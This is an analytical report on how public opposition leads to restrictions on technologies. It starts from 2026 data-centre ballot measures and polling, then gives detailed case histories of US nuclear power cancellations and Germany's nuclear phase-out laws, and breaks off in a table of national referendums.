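# Public backlash and political pressure as drivers of restrictions on AI development

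## How public opposition becomes a limit on a technology

Backlash against a technology is broad, organised public opposition to something that firms or governments are already building or using. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and nuclear weapons all provoked it in the twentieth century, as AI does now. In the United States, much of the anger concerns data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose restriction in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Yet US spending on data-centre construction had just reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, up 93.9 per cent in a year (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*).

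These facts are compatible because construction in October relied on permits that authorities granted months or years earlier, and 41 localities are a small part of the country. But together they raise the question of when opposition changes what firms build, which applies well beyond data centres.

Public alarm sometimes leads to regulation, but there are steps between the two, and a campaign can fail at any of them. A common explanation leaves these steps out. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), for example, describes a recurring cycle in which problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers typically respond with new rules.

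### The ladder of restrictions

The word "restriction" covers both a town council turning down one building and a state closing an entire industry. The table lists five kinds, roughly from narrowest to broadest. Several of the examples come from *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which traced 43 disputes over AI systems from the first complaint to the outcome.

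| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves free | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project refused | One facility on one site | The same facility elsewhere | Local activists blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri |
| Moratorium | New approvals or activity, for a time | Whatever already operates | Some Illinois communities backed a halt on large data centres in 2026 |
| Use ban | One application | Development and every other use | The US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent |
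| Market withdrawal | Sales, purchases, insurance or finance by the firms that leave | Any firm that stays | Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested |
| Phase-out | Existing facilities as well as new ones | The technology in other countries | Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 |

A regulator can create a de facto moratorium by no longer ruling on applications, and this can last for years without a law or a vote.

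*Movements shaping climate futures*, which mapped 649 local movements against energy projects around the world, found that over a quarter of the contested projects had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. That is a useful rough base rate, but counting all of these outcomes as wins for opponents makes the figure hard to interpret, because it includes both plants that open six months late and plants that never open.

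A higher place on the ladder does not guarantee a larger effect either. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it lies outside their jurisdiction. A withdrawal by every large buyer in a market can restrict a company more than a ban that regulators struggle to enforce. Restrictions can also cause displacement, in which the restricted activity moves to another place, firm or method. If one county refuses a developer's project and the developer builds in the next county, the count of refusals rises by one while national capacity stays the same.

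### Five routes from opposition to restriction

Opponents need somewhere to apply pressure. A veto point is a step in the decision process where they can stop or delay a project, such as a permit, court case or referendum. Three of the five routes below go through the state's veto points, and the other two go through firms.

Fights over physical projects usually begin with permits and courts. A developer applies for permission, an authority publishes the plan or holds a hearing, and residents object. The authority refuses, approves or attaches conditions. If it approves, opponents can sue, often over procedure, and a judge may stop work while the case continues. The delay can end the project even if the opponents lose the case. A developer who has borrowed $1 billion at 8 per cent owes $80 million in interest for every year of delay, and may prefer to withdraw.

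Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*, reviewed research on opposition to energy projects and found that it comes from local worries about land, health and money, and from distrust of how developers and officials choose sites. Residents seldom object out of ignorance of the technology. Secrecy makes the distrust worse. In Peculiar, Missouri, non-disclosure agreements kept elected representatives from telling residents the details of a data-centre project.

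Courts can also restrict software, though slowly. When Idaho cut disabled residents' care budgets using a formula it called a trade secret, the people affected argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement for the formula, but Pi and colleagues note that Idaho had still not fully implemented it in 2026.

Referendums are more direct, where the law allows them. Opponents draft a measure, get it on the ballot by collecting enough signatures or persuading a council, and then campaign for a majority. The result may be binding or only advisory, as with some of the Illinois votes on data centres. A referendum can also give voters a veto over future projects. One Wisconsin community voted to require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

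The route through parties and elections has the most steps. Campaigners first have to make the issue matter to voters. A candidate or party then adopts it and wins seats, or frightens rivals into copying the position. After that, a legislative majority must agree on a text, the executive must sign it, courts must uphold it and an agency must enforce it. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central theme of his successful 2026 Senate campaign in Ohio, but that took the issue only as far as the second step, and he might have won without it. The Take It Down Act became a federal statute after years of pressure from survivors of deepfake harassment and public-interest groups.

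Campaigners can also bypass the state and put pressure on firms that buy, finance or supply the technology. They choose a firm with a reputation to lose and publicise its involvement. The firm weighs the bad publicity against the cost of withdrawing, and if it withdraws, its competitors become the next targets. The technology stays legal but loses its market, roughly as happened when European supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients. The pressure can also come from a firm's own staff, as it did at Google over Project Maven. But it works only if the firm is able to withdraw. Google's employees later tried again over Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, and failed because the contract does not allow Google to withdraw its services.

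Finally, firms sometimes restrict their own products when lawsuits or hearings make a rule look likely. They expect a limit of their own design to be milder, and hope that announcing one will make legislators lose interest. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, restricted minors' access to chats after press scrutiny and regulatory pressure, before any of the individual lawsuits against it had been resolved. Such a limit can take effect years before a statute, but the firm can drop it once attention fades unless a law has come to require it.

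### Opinion and salience

Democracies often don't adopt restrictions that most people support in polls. The main reason is salience, meaning how much an issue weighs in people's votes and attention, as distinct from what they answer when asked about it. Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Adding Issues and Institutions*, describe a salient issue as one that people care about and on which their opinions affect which party they support.

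Polling from 2026 shows that opposition to AI can be widespread without AI being a leading concern for voters. Just before the midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a poll in which 72 per cent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, and another survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI as a concern. That spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those staff, 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent named AI or data centres.

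A legislator who ignores the 72 per cent loses few votes, because hardly anyone will choose a candidate on this issue. Supporting a restriction may mean losing donations and local tax revenue, and fighting companies that follow every clause of the bill. Since there is no restriction until a law passes, the legislator can let the bill wait instead of voting against the majority. A referendum removes most of this problem because voters decide the question separately from other issues, such as grocery prices. That probably explains a good part of the gap between local ballots and national law.

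In *Under what conditions can public opinion affect policy-making?*, Garritzmann, Busemeyer and Neimanns draw on a survey about education policy in eight European countries. They conclude that public opinion changes policy when an issue is salient and most people also agree on the direction. If people care but disagree, they can push the issue up the agenda, but the governing parties decide what to do about it. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) finds a similar pattern across seven health and immigration issues in American states, which were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

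Majority support also shrinks when survey questions mention a policy's trade-offs. In the European survey, 72 per cent supported higher spending on education. Support fell to 48 per cent when the question mentioned higher taxes, and to 25 per cent when the money would come from other welfare programmes. A poll on AI that leaves out the trade-offs of a restriction is likely to overstate support in a similar way.

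The importance voters give an issue can change. In January 2026 AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, but its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue. A trigger event, meaning an accident, scandal or disclosure that suddenly raises attention to a technology's risks, can cause a similar rise in days. The top of the list is still hard to reach. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in late October.

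### Two ways to misread the history

To credit opponents with a restriction, one has to know whether the technology would have stalled anyway, which is the counterfactual problem. If a country stops ordering nuclear reactors five years after protests begin, the protests may have caused the halt, but so may high interest rates, weak demand for electricity or cheap gas.

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many contemporaries thought inevitable. If so, restraint is more feasible than it looks. Responding to a similar collection of cases on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether contingent historical and cultural factors had really held back each technology on the list. The question is fair, and experts disagree about the answer even for well-studied cases.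 Verma and colleagues trace nuclear power's troubles largely to designers who gave communities no say, while an economist might start with construction costs.

To help judge whether opposition or cost limited a technology, one can ask whether orders fell before the opposition grew, and how the same technology fared in countries where opposition was weak. But the two causes may be hard to separate, since opposition can itself raise costs. For example, a lawsuit that adds two years to construction also adds interest, which the accounts record as a financing cost.

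The selection problem is that people write about and commemorate famous restrictions, while a protest that failed in a month leaves almost no trace. The sociologist Doug McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, calls this "selection on the dependent variable": scholars study major movements and conclude that movements are common and powerful.

McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to correct for it in *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012). They studied 20 American communities where a movement might have arisen because each faced a proposal for an energy project with officially recognised environmental risks. Only one community, where 24 of the 28 protests took place, produced an opposition movement, and it was short-lived. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

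The wider literature leans towards success too. *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action* covered 113 studies, of which 37 claimed complete success and 18 mostly failure, and it called for more research on failures. Selection also affects the "over a quarter" figure for contested energy projects, because its denominator includes only projects that met resistance.

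Lessons from older cases may apply poorly to AI, even if they are correct. A commenter in the forum discussion *Efficacy of AI activism* argued that earlier campaigns never faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or policymakers who saw the technology as uniquely important to national competitiveness. It is debatable whether this is fully true of nuclear power, which governments tied closely to national strength, but the argument is a reason to compare how campaigns worked as well as whether they succeeded.

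### Four questions for every case

Four questions make technologies as different as reactors, seeds and chatbots comparable.

1. What triggered the opposition? Harm that has already happened, to identifiable people and with an identifiable cause, gives opponents much more to work with than a forecast does.
2. Which veto points did opponents use? A large movement with no permit to contest and no court to hear it may achieve less than a dozen residents at a zoning hearing.
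3. What substitute existed? In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had set students' A-level grades and used teachers' assessments instead, within weeks of the results. Pi and colleagues found three other disputes that also ended in the year they began, and in all of them the harm was plain and a cheap alternative was at hand. The 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs had neither advantage, and it went unmet.
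4. How long did the restriction last? Reversal, the repeal, lapse or weakening of a restriction, can come decades later, so a case that looked settled in 2000 may look quite different in 2026.

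## Nuclear power in the United States: protest, accident and cost

American electric utilities ordered 251 nuclear reactors between 1953 and 1978, then none for about thirty years. Growth ended because utilities stopped buying reactors. Congress never banned new ones, and the federal government continued to support the technology. It is less clear how much opponents of nuclear power influenced the utilities' decisions.

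By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45 per cent of the capacity they had ordered, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The study counted a reactor as ordered once a utility had contracted for its steam supply system, because cancelling became expensive only at that point.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
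|---|---|---|
| To 1971 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

Reactor orders peaked at 41 in 1973 and fell to 4 in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Cancellations continued after 1982. Utilities eventually dropped 121 of 253 reactors, 50 of them after construction had begun, according to a later tally by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, cited in the Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*.

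### Licensing hearings and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

A utility needed one federal licence to build a reactor and another to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Residents and environmental groups could join the licensing hearings as "intervenors", with the right to present evidence and question the utility's witnesses. Hearing boards almost never refused a licence, so intervenors could realistically win only delay, extra safety conditions and publicity.

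Delay did the most damage to projects that were already weak. On Cayuga Lake in New York, residents feared that warm water from the planned Bell Station reactor would pollute the lake, and the utility dropped the plan in 1972. In Indiana, a design review delayed the Bailly reactor, and consumer groups prolonged the delay by intervening. The construction permit expired during the delay, and the utility abandoned the project in 1981. The intervention was not the only cause, because by then the reactor had also lost its cost advantage.

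Opponents of nuclear power won their most important early victory in court. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major decisions, and the Atomic Energy Commission had read this duty narrowly. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission had to carry out its own full review of each plant and consider the alternatives. The commission spent more than a year rewriting its procedures and issued hardly any construction permits in that time, which amounted to a moratorium.

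The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975 and is still running. Even after the ruling, utilities ordered 79 reactors in two years. The ruling's effect was more gradual, as each later application needed a longer review, which gave intervenors more to contest.

### Ballot initiatives and California's 1976 law

In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. It would have restricted both existing and new reactors unless the industry met strict conditions on safety and liability. Six more states rejected similar measures that November, with roughly 60 to 70 per cent voting no.

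The California campaign had an effect anyway. Days before the June vote, the state legislature passed a milder law, partly to give voters an alternative to the initiative. It barred the state from certifying sites for new reactors until the federal government had resolved how to reprocess or dispose of spent fuel. The United States still has no permanent disposal site, so that condition has never been met. The law contributed to the cancellation of four reactors within three years, two at Sundesert in 1978 and two at Stanislaus in 1979.

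Utilities challenged California's law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in April 1983. The justices agreed that radiation safety was a federal matter, but accepted that California had acted for economic reasons. Without a disposal site, spent fuel could pile up until reactors had to close, and customers would pay for the idle plants. States could therefore block new reactors as long as they did so for economic reasons.

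Montana's voters passed an initiative in 1978 that made new reactors subject to a referendum, and Oregon's voters adopted a similar rule in 1980, along with a waste condition like California's. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia kept their restrictions on new reactors for decades before repealing them between 2016 and 2022. California's was still in force in 2025.

### The occupations at Seabrook

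Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, became the best-known site of direct action. In 1976 the NRC permitted the Public Service Company of New Hampshire to build two reactors there, and opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance, a network of groups committed to nonviolence. Police arrested 18 people at its first occupation in August 1976 and about 180 at the second, three weeks later. On 1 May 1977 they arrested 1,414 people, and the state held hundreds of them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks.

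The occupations made nuclear power a national issue but did not delay construction for long. Opposition to the company's financing was more effective. The company had begun charging customers for the reactors before they produced any electricity, and in 1978 Hugh Gallen won the governorship after campaigning against the charge. The state banned the charge in 1979, which left the company more dependent on borrowing. The owners abandoned the second reactor in 1984, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

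Builders finished Seabrook's first reactor in 1986. Neighbouring Massachusetts, part of which lay inside the evacuation zone, refused to take part in emergency planning, and the NRC did not grant a full-power licence until 1990. The plant's owner went bankrupt in 1988, while it was still not allowed to run the reactor. The campaign against Seabrook helped to bankrupt the owner, but the plant has produced electricity ever since it was licensed.

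### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and researchers have never established that the accident killed anyone.

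The accident was still a trigger event, largely because the industry had assured the public that one could not happen. The share of Americans who told CBS News and *The New York Times* that they approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in July 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979. The 1977 figure shows that most of the public still favoured new reactors in the years when orders collapsed, so any opposition that contributed to the collapse came from organised minorities in hearings, courts and state capitals.

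The NRC issued no operating licences for ten months. It also began to require approved state and local evacuation plans before licensing a plant, and follow-up studies led to further standards that delayed reactors already under construction. The evacuation rule let a county or state block a licence by refusing to plan, so opponents, who had lost almost every statewide vote on existing reactors, now needed the support of only one local government.

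The Three Mile Island accident was probably not the main reason the American reactor fleet stopped growing, although Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it halted that growth. Utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before it, and 52 of the 100 cancellations up to 1982 came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share of cancellations before the accident at 40 per cent for the period from 1960 to 2010. Koomey writes in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

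That evidence concerns new orders. It does not rule out a large effect on reactors still under construction in 1979, which had to meet rules introduced after they were designed.

### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, is the clearest American case of opponents stopping a finished reactor. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in the mid-1960s at an estimated cost of $65 million to $75 million. Local opponents contested the construction permit at length, and LILCO did not receive it until 1973, the year it had expected to open the plant. By then the company had also enlarged the reactor by about half, which meant redesigning it.

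Construction then went badly for reasons that had little to do with protest. Productivity was poor, new federal rules required changes to finished work, and in 1983 a crankshaft broke in one of the emergency generators. State regulators later found that mismanagement had wasted about $1.4 billion. Opposition was also growing, and in June 1979, soon after the Three Mile Island accident, some 15,000 people protested at the site and police arrested about 600.

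The decisive dispute was over whether residents could evacuate safely by road. Long Island is narrow, and many people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, voted 15 to 1 that no safe evacuation was possible, and declined to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. LILCO wrote a plan that relied on its own employees to direct traffic, but they had no legal authority to do so.

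The NRC allowed low-power tests in 1985. Two years later it changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's plan when local governments refused to cooperate, and it granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had already agreed to sell the plant to a state authority for one dollar, in return for rate increases that passed most of the cost to its customers. Shoreham had cost nearly $6 billion and never operated commercially.

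Shoreham's estimated cost had already passed $3 billion, some forty times the original budget, when the county withdrew in 1983. The evacuation dispute then added about six years of interest and closed the plant. Opponents did stop Shoreham, but most of its notorious overrun either came before the county withdrew or resulted from the builders' own mistakes.

### Studies of construction cost

Reactors had become far more expensive across the country. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while plants of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200. Researchers disagree about why costs rose, partly because they measure cost differently.

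Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman compiled the costs of 99 American reactors in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007). "Busbar cost" is the full cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, interest and operation. They found that some cost forecasts for the next generation of reactors were far below what utilities had paid.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. They used "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if it could be built overnight, with no interest to pay. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea, so the researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive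 over time. In the United States, costs and construction times rose sharply for plants that were still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

That last result supports the view that the accident and the reaction to it did great damage. Nordhaus draws this conclusion in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, arguing that the country stopped building reactors because costs soared at the plants then under construction, about a third of the fleet. But results varied widely even among these plants, which were all built under the same federal rules. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the 2016 study, builders completed the second St. Lucie reactor in Florida in six years and at a competitive price.

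Within weeks, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of the actual cost of a project that takes a decade. They also pointed out that South Korea was the only country with falling costs in the modern period, and that its figures came from its nuclear utility without an independent audit. They agreed that Three Mile Island had raised costs through both new rules and longer construction.

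The objection that overnight cost excludes interest matters for judging protest, because intervenors mainly achieved delay, and most of what delay adds to a budget is interest. A study that uses overnight cost will count redesign and extra labour but understate the cost of a lawsuit that stops work on a half-built plant.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, calculated a learning rate for 107 American plants, meaning the percentage by which cost falls each time total installed capacity doubles. Forecasters usually assume a rate between 1 and 10 per cent for nuclear power. The measured rate was minus 115 per cent, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost of a new plant by 2.15. Repeating a design did not reduce costs either, as the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs studied.

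They then divided the cost of one common reactor type into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. According to the government database behind these figures, the rise was mostly due to safety regulation, including constant redesign, rework and managers' preoccupation with inspections.

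A closer analysis of the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, found a smaller role for regulation. Direct interference from safety inspection and quality control explained roughly 30 per cent of the increase in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. This figure is a poor guide to how regulation affected the cost of whole plants in the 1970s. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total, four-fifths of the increase in the building's cost came after 1987, and the figure leaves out safety rules that affected cost through design or morale.

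Labour productivity is more informative about the period of protest. The rate at which workers installed steel and concrete in reactors dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Over the whole period, it fell five to six times faster than in construction generally. Some of the decline was due to bad management. In a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27 per cent of their unproductive time to missing tools and materials.

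### Slower demand and expensive money

Utilities had ordered reactors when electricity use was growing by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles demand in a decade. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3 per cent, a rate that takes about 24 years to double demand. Power from a reactor planned for 1982 might not be needed until the 1990s.

Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak demand. Koomey calculates that this margin jumped to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. Utilities responded immediately, postponing about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They cited worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

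Borrowing became harder at the same time. In 1965, 89 per cent of private utilities in one sample had bond ratings above Baa, a grade at which many large investors stop buying. By 1980, only 37 per cent did. Interest rates peaked near 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. This affected reactors more than coal plants because reactors cost more and took longer to build, so each one tied up borrowed money for years before earning anything.

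### Protest against cost

Utilities told the Energy Information Administration why they had cancelled 100 reactors. They cited lower forecasts of demand for 52 of them, financial constraints for 44, regulation for 38 and the improved economics of alternatives for 18, and gave more than one reason for many reactors. No utility named regulation as the sole cause of a cancellation. State authorities forced six cancellations by refusing to certify plants. Their grounds included doubts about demand and, for two reactors at Jamesport on Long Island, a preference for a coal-fired plant. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) had ranked the causes similarly for Congress, listing slower growth in demand first among five and the acceptability of nuclear power fourth.

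Utilities' own explanations deserve some suspicion. The utilities wanted state regulators to let them recover their losses from customers, and a demand forecast that everyone had got wrong was a better excuse than poor management. But the timing supports their explanations, since orders fell at the same time as demand.

Slower growth in demand cannot be the whole explanation either, because it affected every kind of power plant. Utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units between 1972 and 1982, which together had about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. The most likely reasons utilities cancelled reactors first are their cost, their long construction times and the uncertainty about both, all of which opposition could worsen.

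Opponents could hurt utilities' finances most directly by delaying plants, and the cost of a delay depended on interest rates. Suppose a utility had borrowed $2 billion to build a plant and a dispute delayed its opening by two years. The debt would grow by about $250 million at 6 per cent interest and by about $645 million at 15 per cent, so the same lawsuit would have added more than twice as much debt in 1981 as in the 1960s. Consumer activists also pressed state commissions to hold down electricity prices, which left utilities with less money of their own to build with. Opponents may therefore have caused some of the financial constraints that utilities reported.

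A stronger version of the protest explanation is common in debates about AI. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes a "regulatory ratchet" in which the NRC tightened rules until new plants were uneconomical, and the forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* credits activists who exploited Three Mile Island. Neither separates the effect of regulation from that of falling demand. Some of the new rules addressed defects that engineers found as larger reactors came into service, and regulators would probably have adopted those rules without any protest.

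The evidence that protest was the main cause of high reactor costs is mixed. In South Korea, where protest was weak, reported costs stayed low. But costs rose in France, which built most of its reactors despite early protests and without an accident like Three Mile Island. More recently, opponents of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia won no significant delay, yet the estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, and the final cost exceeded $30 billion.

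On this evidence, weak demand and expensive borrowing would probably have ended the ordering boom of the early 1970s even without protest. Opponents were decisive at a few plants, including Shoreham and probably the four that California's law affected. They also made many others slower and more expensive to build, though no study has isolated by how much.

Opposition may have mattered more afterwards in keeping utilities from ordering any new plants. In the late 1980s, GAO listed increased costs and strong public opposition as barriers to a new plant. But utilities had cheap gas and spare capacity, so they had little reason to find out whether the public would accept one.

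## Nuclear phase-outs in Germany and elsewhere, and their reversals

American opponents of nuclear power succeeded mostly against reactors that had not yet opened. In Germany, opponents eventually won a phase-out law, which closed even reactors that worked well and made money. Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of German electricity before the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, 48 years after the first big occupation of a reactor site. Only parliament could pass a phase-out law, so the outcome at each stage depended on which party needed which voters.

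### Wyhl and the rise of the Greens

In February 1975 builders began work on a reactor near Wyhl, a wine-growing village in Baden-Württemberg in south-western Germany. Local farmers and winegrowers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would dim the sunlight on their grapes, and occupied the site. Police removed them after two days. On 23 February about 28,000 people gathered at the site, and protesters retook it and held it for more than eight months. Courts halted construction and later allowed it to continue, but the state government postponed the plant in 1983 and it was never built.

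The winegrowers were awkward opponents for the state's governing party, the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU), because many of them voted for it. But few seem to have changed their vote over the reactor. The CDU won the 1976 state election with 56.7 per cent of the vote, a larger share than four years earlier. Occupations elsewhere achieved less, partly because police were better prepared. Utilities completed the reactors at Brokdorf and Grohnde despite large and sometimes violent protests, and ran them until the end of 2021.

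In the 1970s the CDU, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) all supported nuclear power, so voters who opposed it had no party to choose. Activists from the anti-nuclear, peace and environmental movements founded the Greens as a national party in 1980. Germany gives parties seats in proportion to their votes once they reach 5 per cent, and in 1983 the Greens entered the federal parliament, the Bundestag, with 5.6 per cent. The same votes, spread thinly across the country, would probably have won no seats under British or American rules.

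The Greens, then a new party, mattered most to the SPD, which was losing young, educated voters to them. The SPD had also lost its coalition partner in 1982, when the FDP left to govern with the CDU. To return to power, the SPD would have to win back voters from the Greens or form a coalition with them.

### Chernobyl and the exit law of 2002

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Rain brought radioactive material down over southern Germany, and parents kept their children out of sandpits while federal and state authorities published conflicting limits for radioactivity in milk. The accident was a trigger event because a debate about the probability of harm became an immediate concern about which foods were safe. In August the SPD adopted a policy of phasing out nuclear power within ten years.

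Germany did not pass a phase-out law until sixteen years after Chernobyl. The CDU and FDP won the 1987 election and stayed in government until 1998. The accident did discourage new projects, and the three reactors that opened in 1988 and 1989, all begun before it, were the last that Germany built and the last to close.

In 1998 the SPD won 298 of the 669 seats in the Bundestag and needed the Greens' 47 for a majority. The Greens had won only 6.7 per cent of the vote, but many of their members had entered politics to end nuclear power, and the party could hardly join a government that refused to do so. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder also needed the support of industrial workers and their unions, who worried about jobs and electricity prices, and he wanted to avoid paying compensation to utilities.

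The German government negotiated a slow exit with the utilities in 2000. Each reactor received an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Utilities could transfer an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. In return, the government promised not to obstruct the plants while they ran. The law implementing the agreement took effect in April 2002 and also banned new reactors. On this schedule, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

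### The extension of 2010

The CDU and FDP had voted against the phase-out law and promised to change it. Angela Merkel of the CDU became chancellor in 2005, but she governed with the SPD until 2009 and left the law unchanged. In the 2009 election the FDP won 14.6 per cent of the vote, its best result ever, with strong support from business owners and the self-employed, and it and the CDU had a majority without the SPD. In 2010 they extended the lives of older reactors by eight years and newer ones by fourteen.

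This reversal was unpopular from the start, and it had become a political problem for Merkel months before Fukushima. Most Germans opposed it in polls, and in April 2010 more than 100,000 people formed a human chain between two reactors in the north. The government had lost its majority in the upper house, which represents the states, so it passed the extension without that chamber's consent, and several states sued. By the end of the year the Greens were polling around 20 per cent nationally.

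### Fukushima and the second exit law

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. The next day about 60,000 people formed a human chain from Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg, to the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant, a protest planned before the accident. On 14 March Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on extending reactor lifetimes, and the authorities then ordered the oldest reactors to shut down.

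Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had governed since 1953, was due to vote on 27 March. Its premier, Stefan Mappus, was among the strongest supporters of the extension and had just spent €4.7 billion of public money on a large stake in EnBW, a utility that ran reactors. To keep the state, the CDU needed moderate voters who no longer trusted nuclear power. The moratorium looked like an attempt to win them, and days before the election the press published minutes in which the federal economics minister appeared to tell business leaders that it was.

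| Party | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| CDU | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Greens | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| SPD | 25.2% | 23.1% |
| FDP | 10.7% | 5.3% |

The Greens and SPD won 71 seats to 67 for the CDU and FDP, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green premier of a German state. The CDU received more votes than in 2006 but lost because turnout rose by about 13 percentage points and many of the additional voters chose the Greens. Fukushima was one reason, but a bitter dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart had already mobilised many of the same people.

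On 30 June the Bundestag passed a second exit law by 513 votes to 79. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), eight reactors closed when the law took effect in August, and the rest had to close by the end of 2022. The final date was close to the one implied by the 2002 law, but this time the CDU voted for the exit. The party had lost its stronghold and its coalition partner was collapsing in the polls, so it had good reason to remove the issue that most divided it from the Greens, a possible future partner.

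It is hard to say how much protest contributed. Fukushima alone cannot explain the decision, since most countries with reactors kept them. *Efficacy of AI activism*, a forum post based on a few hours' reading per case, includes a guess that protest raised the probability of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. That seems reasonable for the demonstrations of 2010 and 2011, but low for the whole movement since Wyhl. Without that movement, the governing parties might not have had a Green party to lose voters to or an earlier exit law to return to.

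### The last closures

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut Germany's gas supply just before the last three reactors were due to close. The SPD was governing with the Greens and the FDP. The FDP wanted to keep the reactors running longer, while the Greens had to answer to members who saw the nuclear exit as a founding aim. Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD settled the dispute by letting all three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

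In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 per cent of respondents called the closure wrong and 34 per cent called it right. Opinion had turned against the phase-out, but supporters of nuclear power now needed a majority in parliament to change the law, and the governing coalition could not survive without the Greens.

### Referendums in other countries

Elsewhere, voters often decided the matter directly, though governments had a good deal of freedom in how they responded.

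| Country and year | Question | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Open the finished Zwentendorf plant? | 50.5% no | Parliament banned nuclear power |
| Sweden, 1980 | Which of three phase-out plans? | 39.1% and 18.9% for the slower plans, 38.7% for closure within ten years | Parliament set a deadline of 2010, then dropped it |
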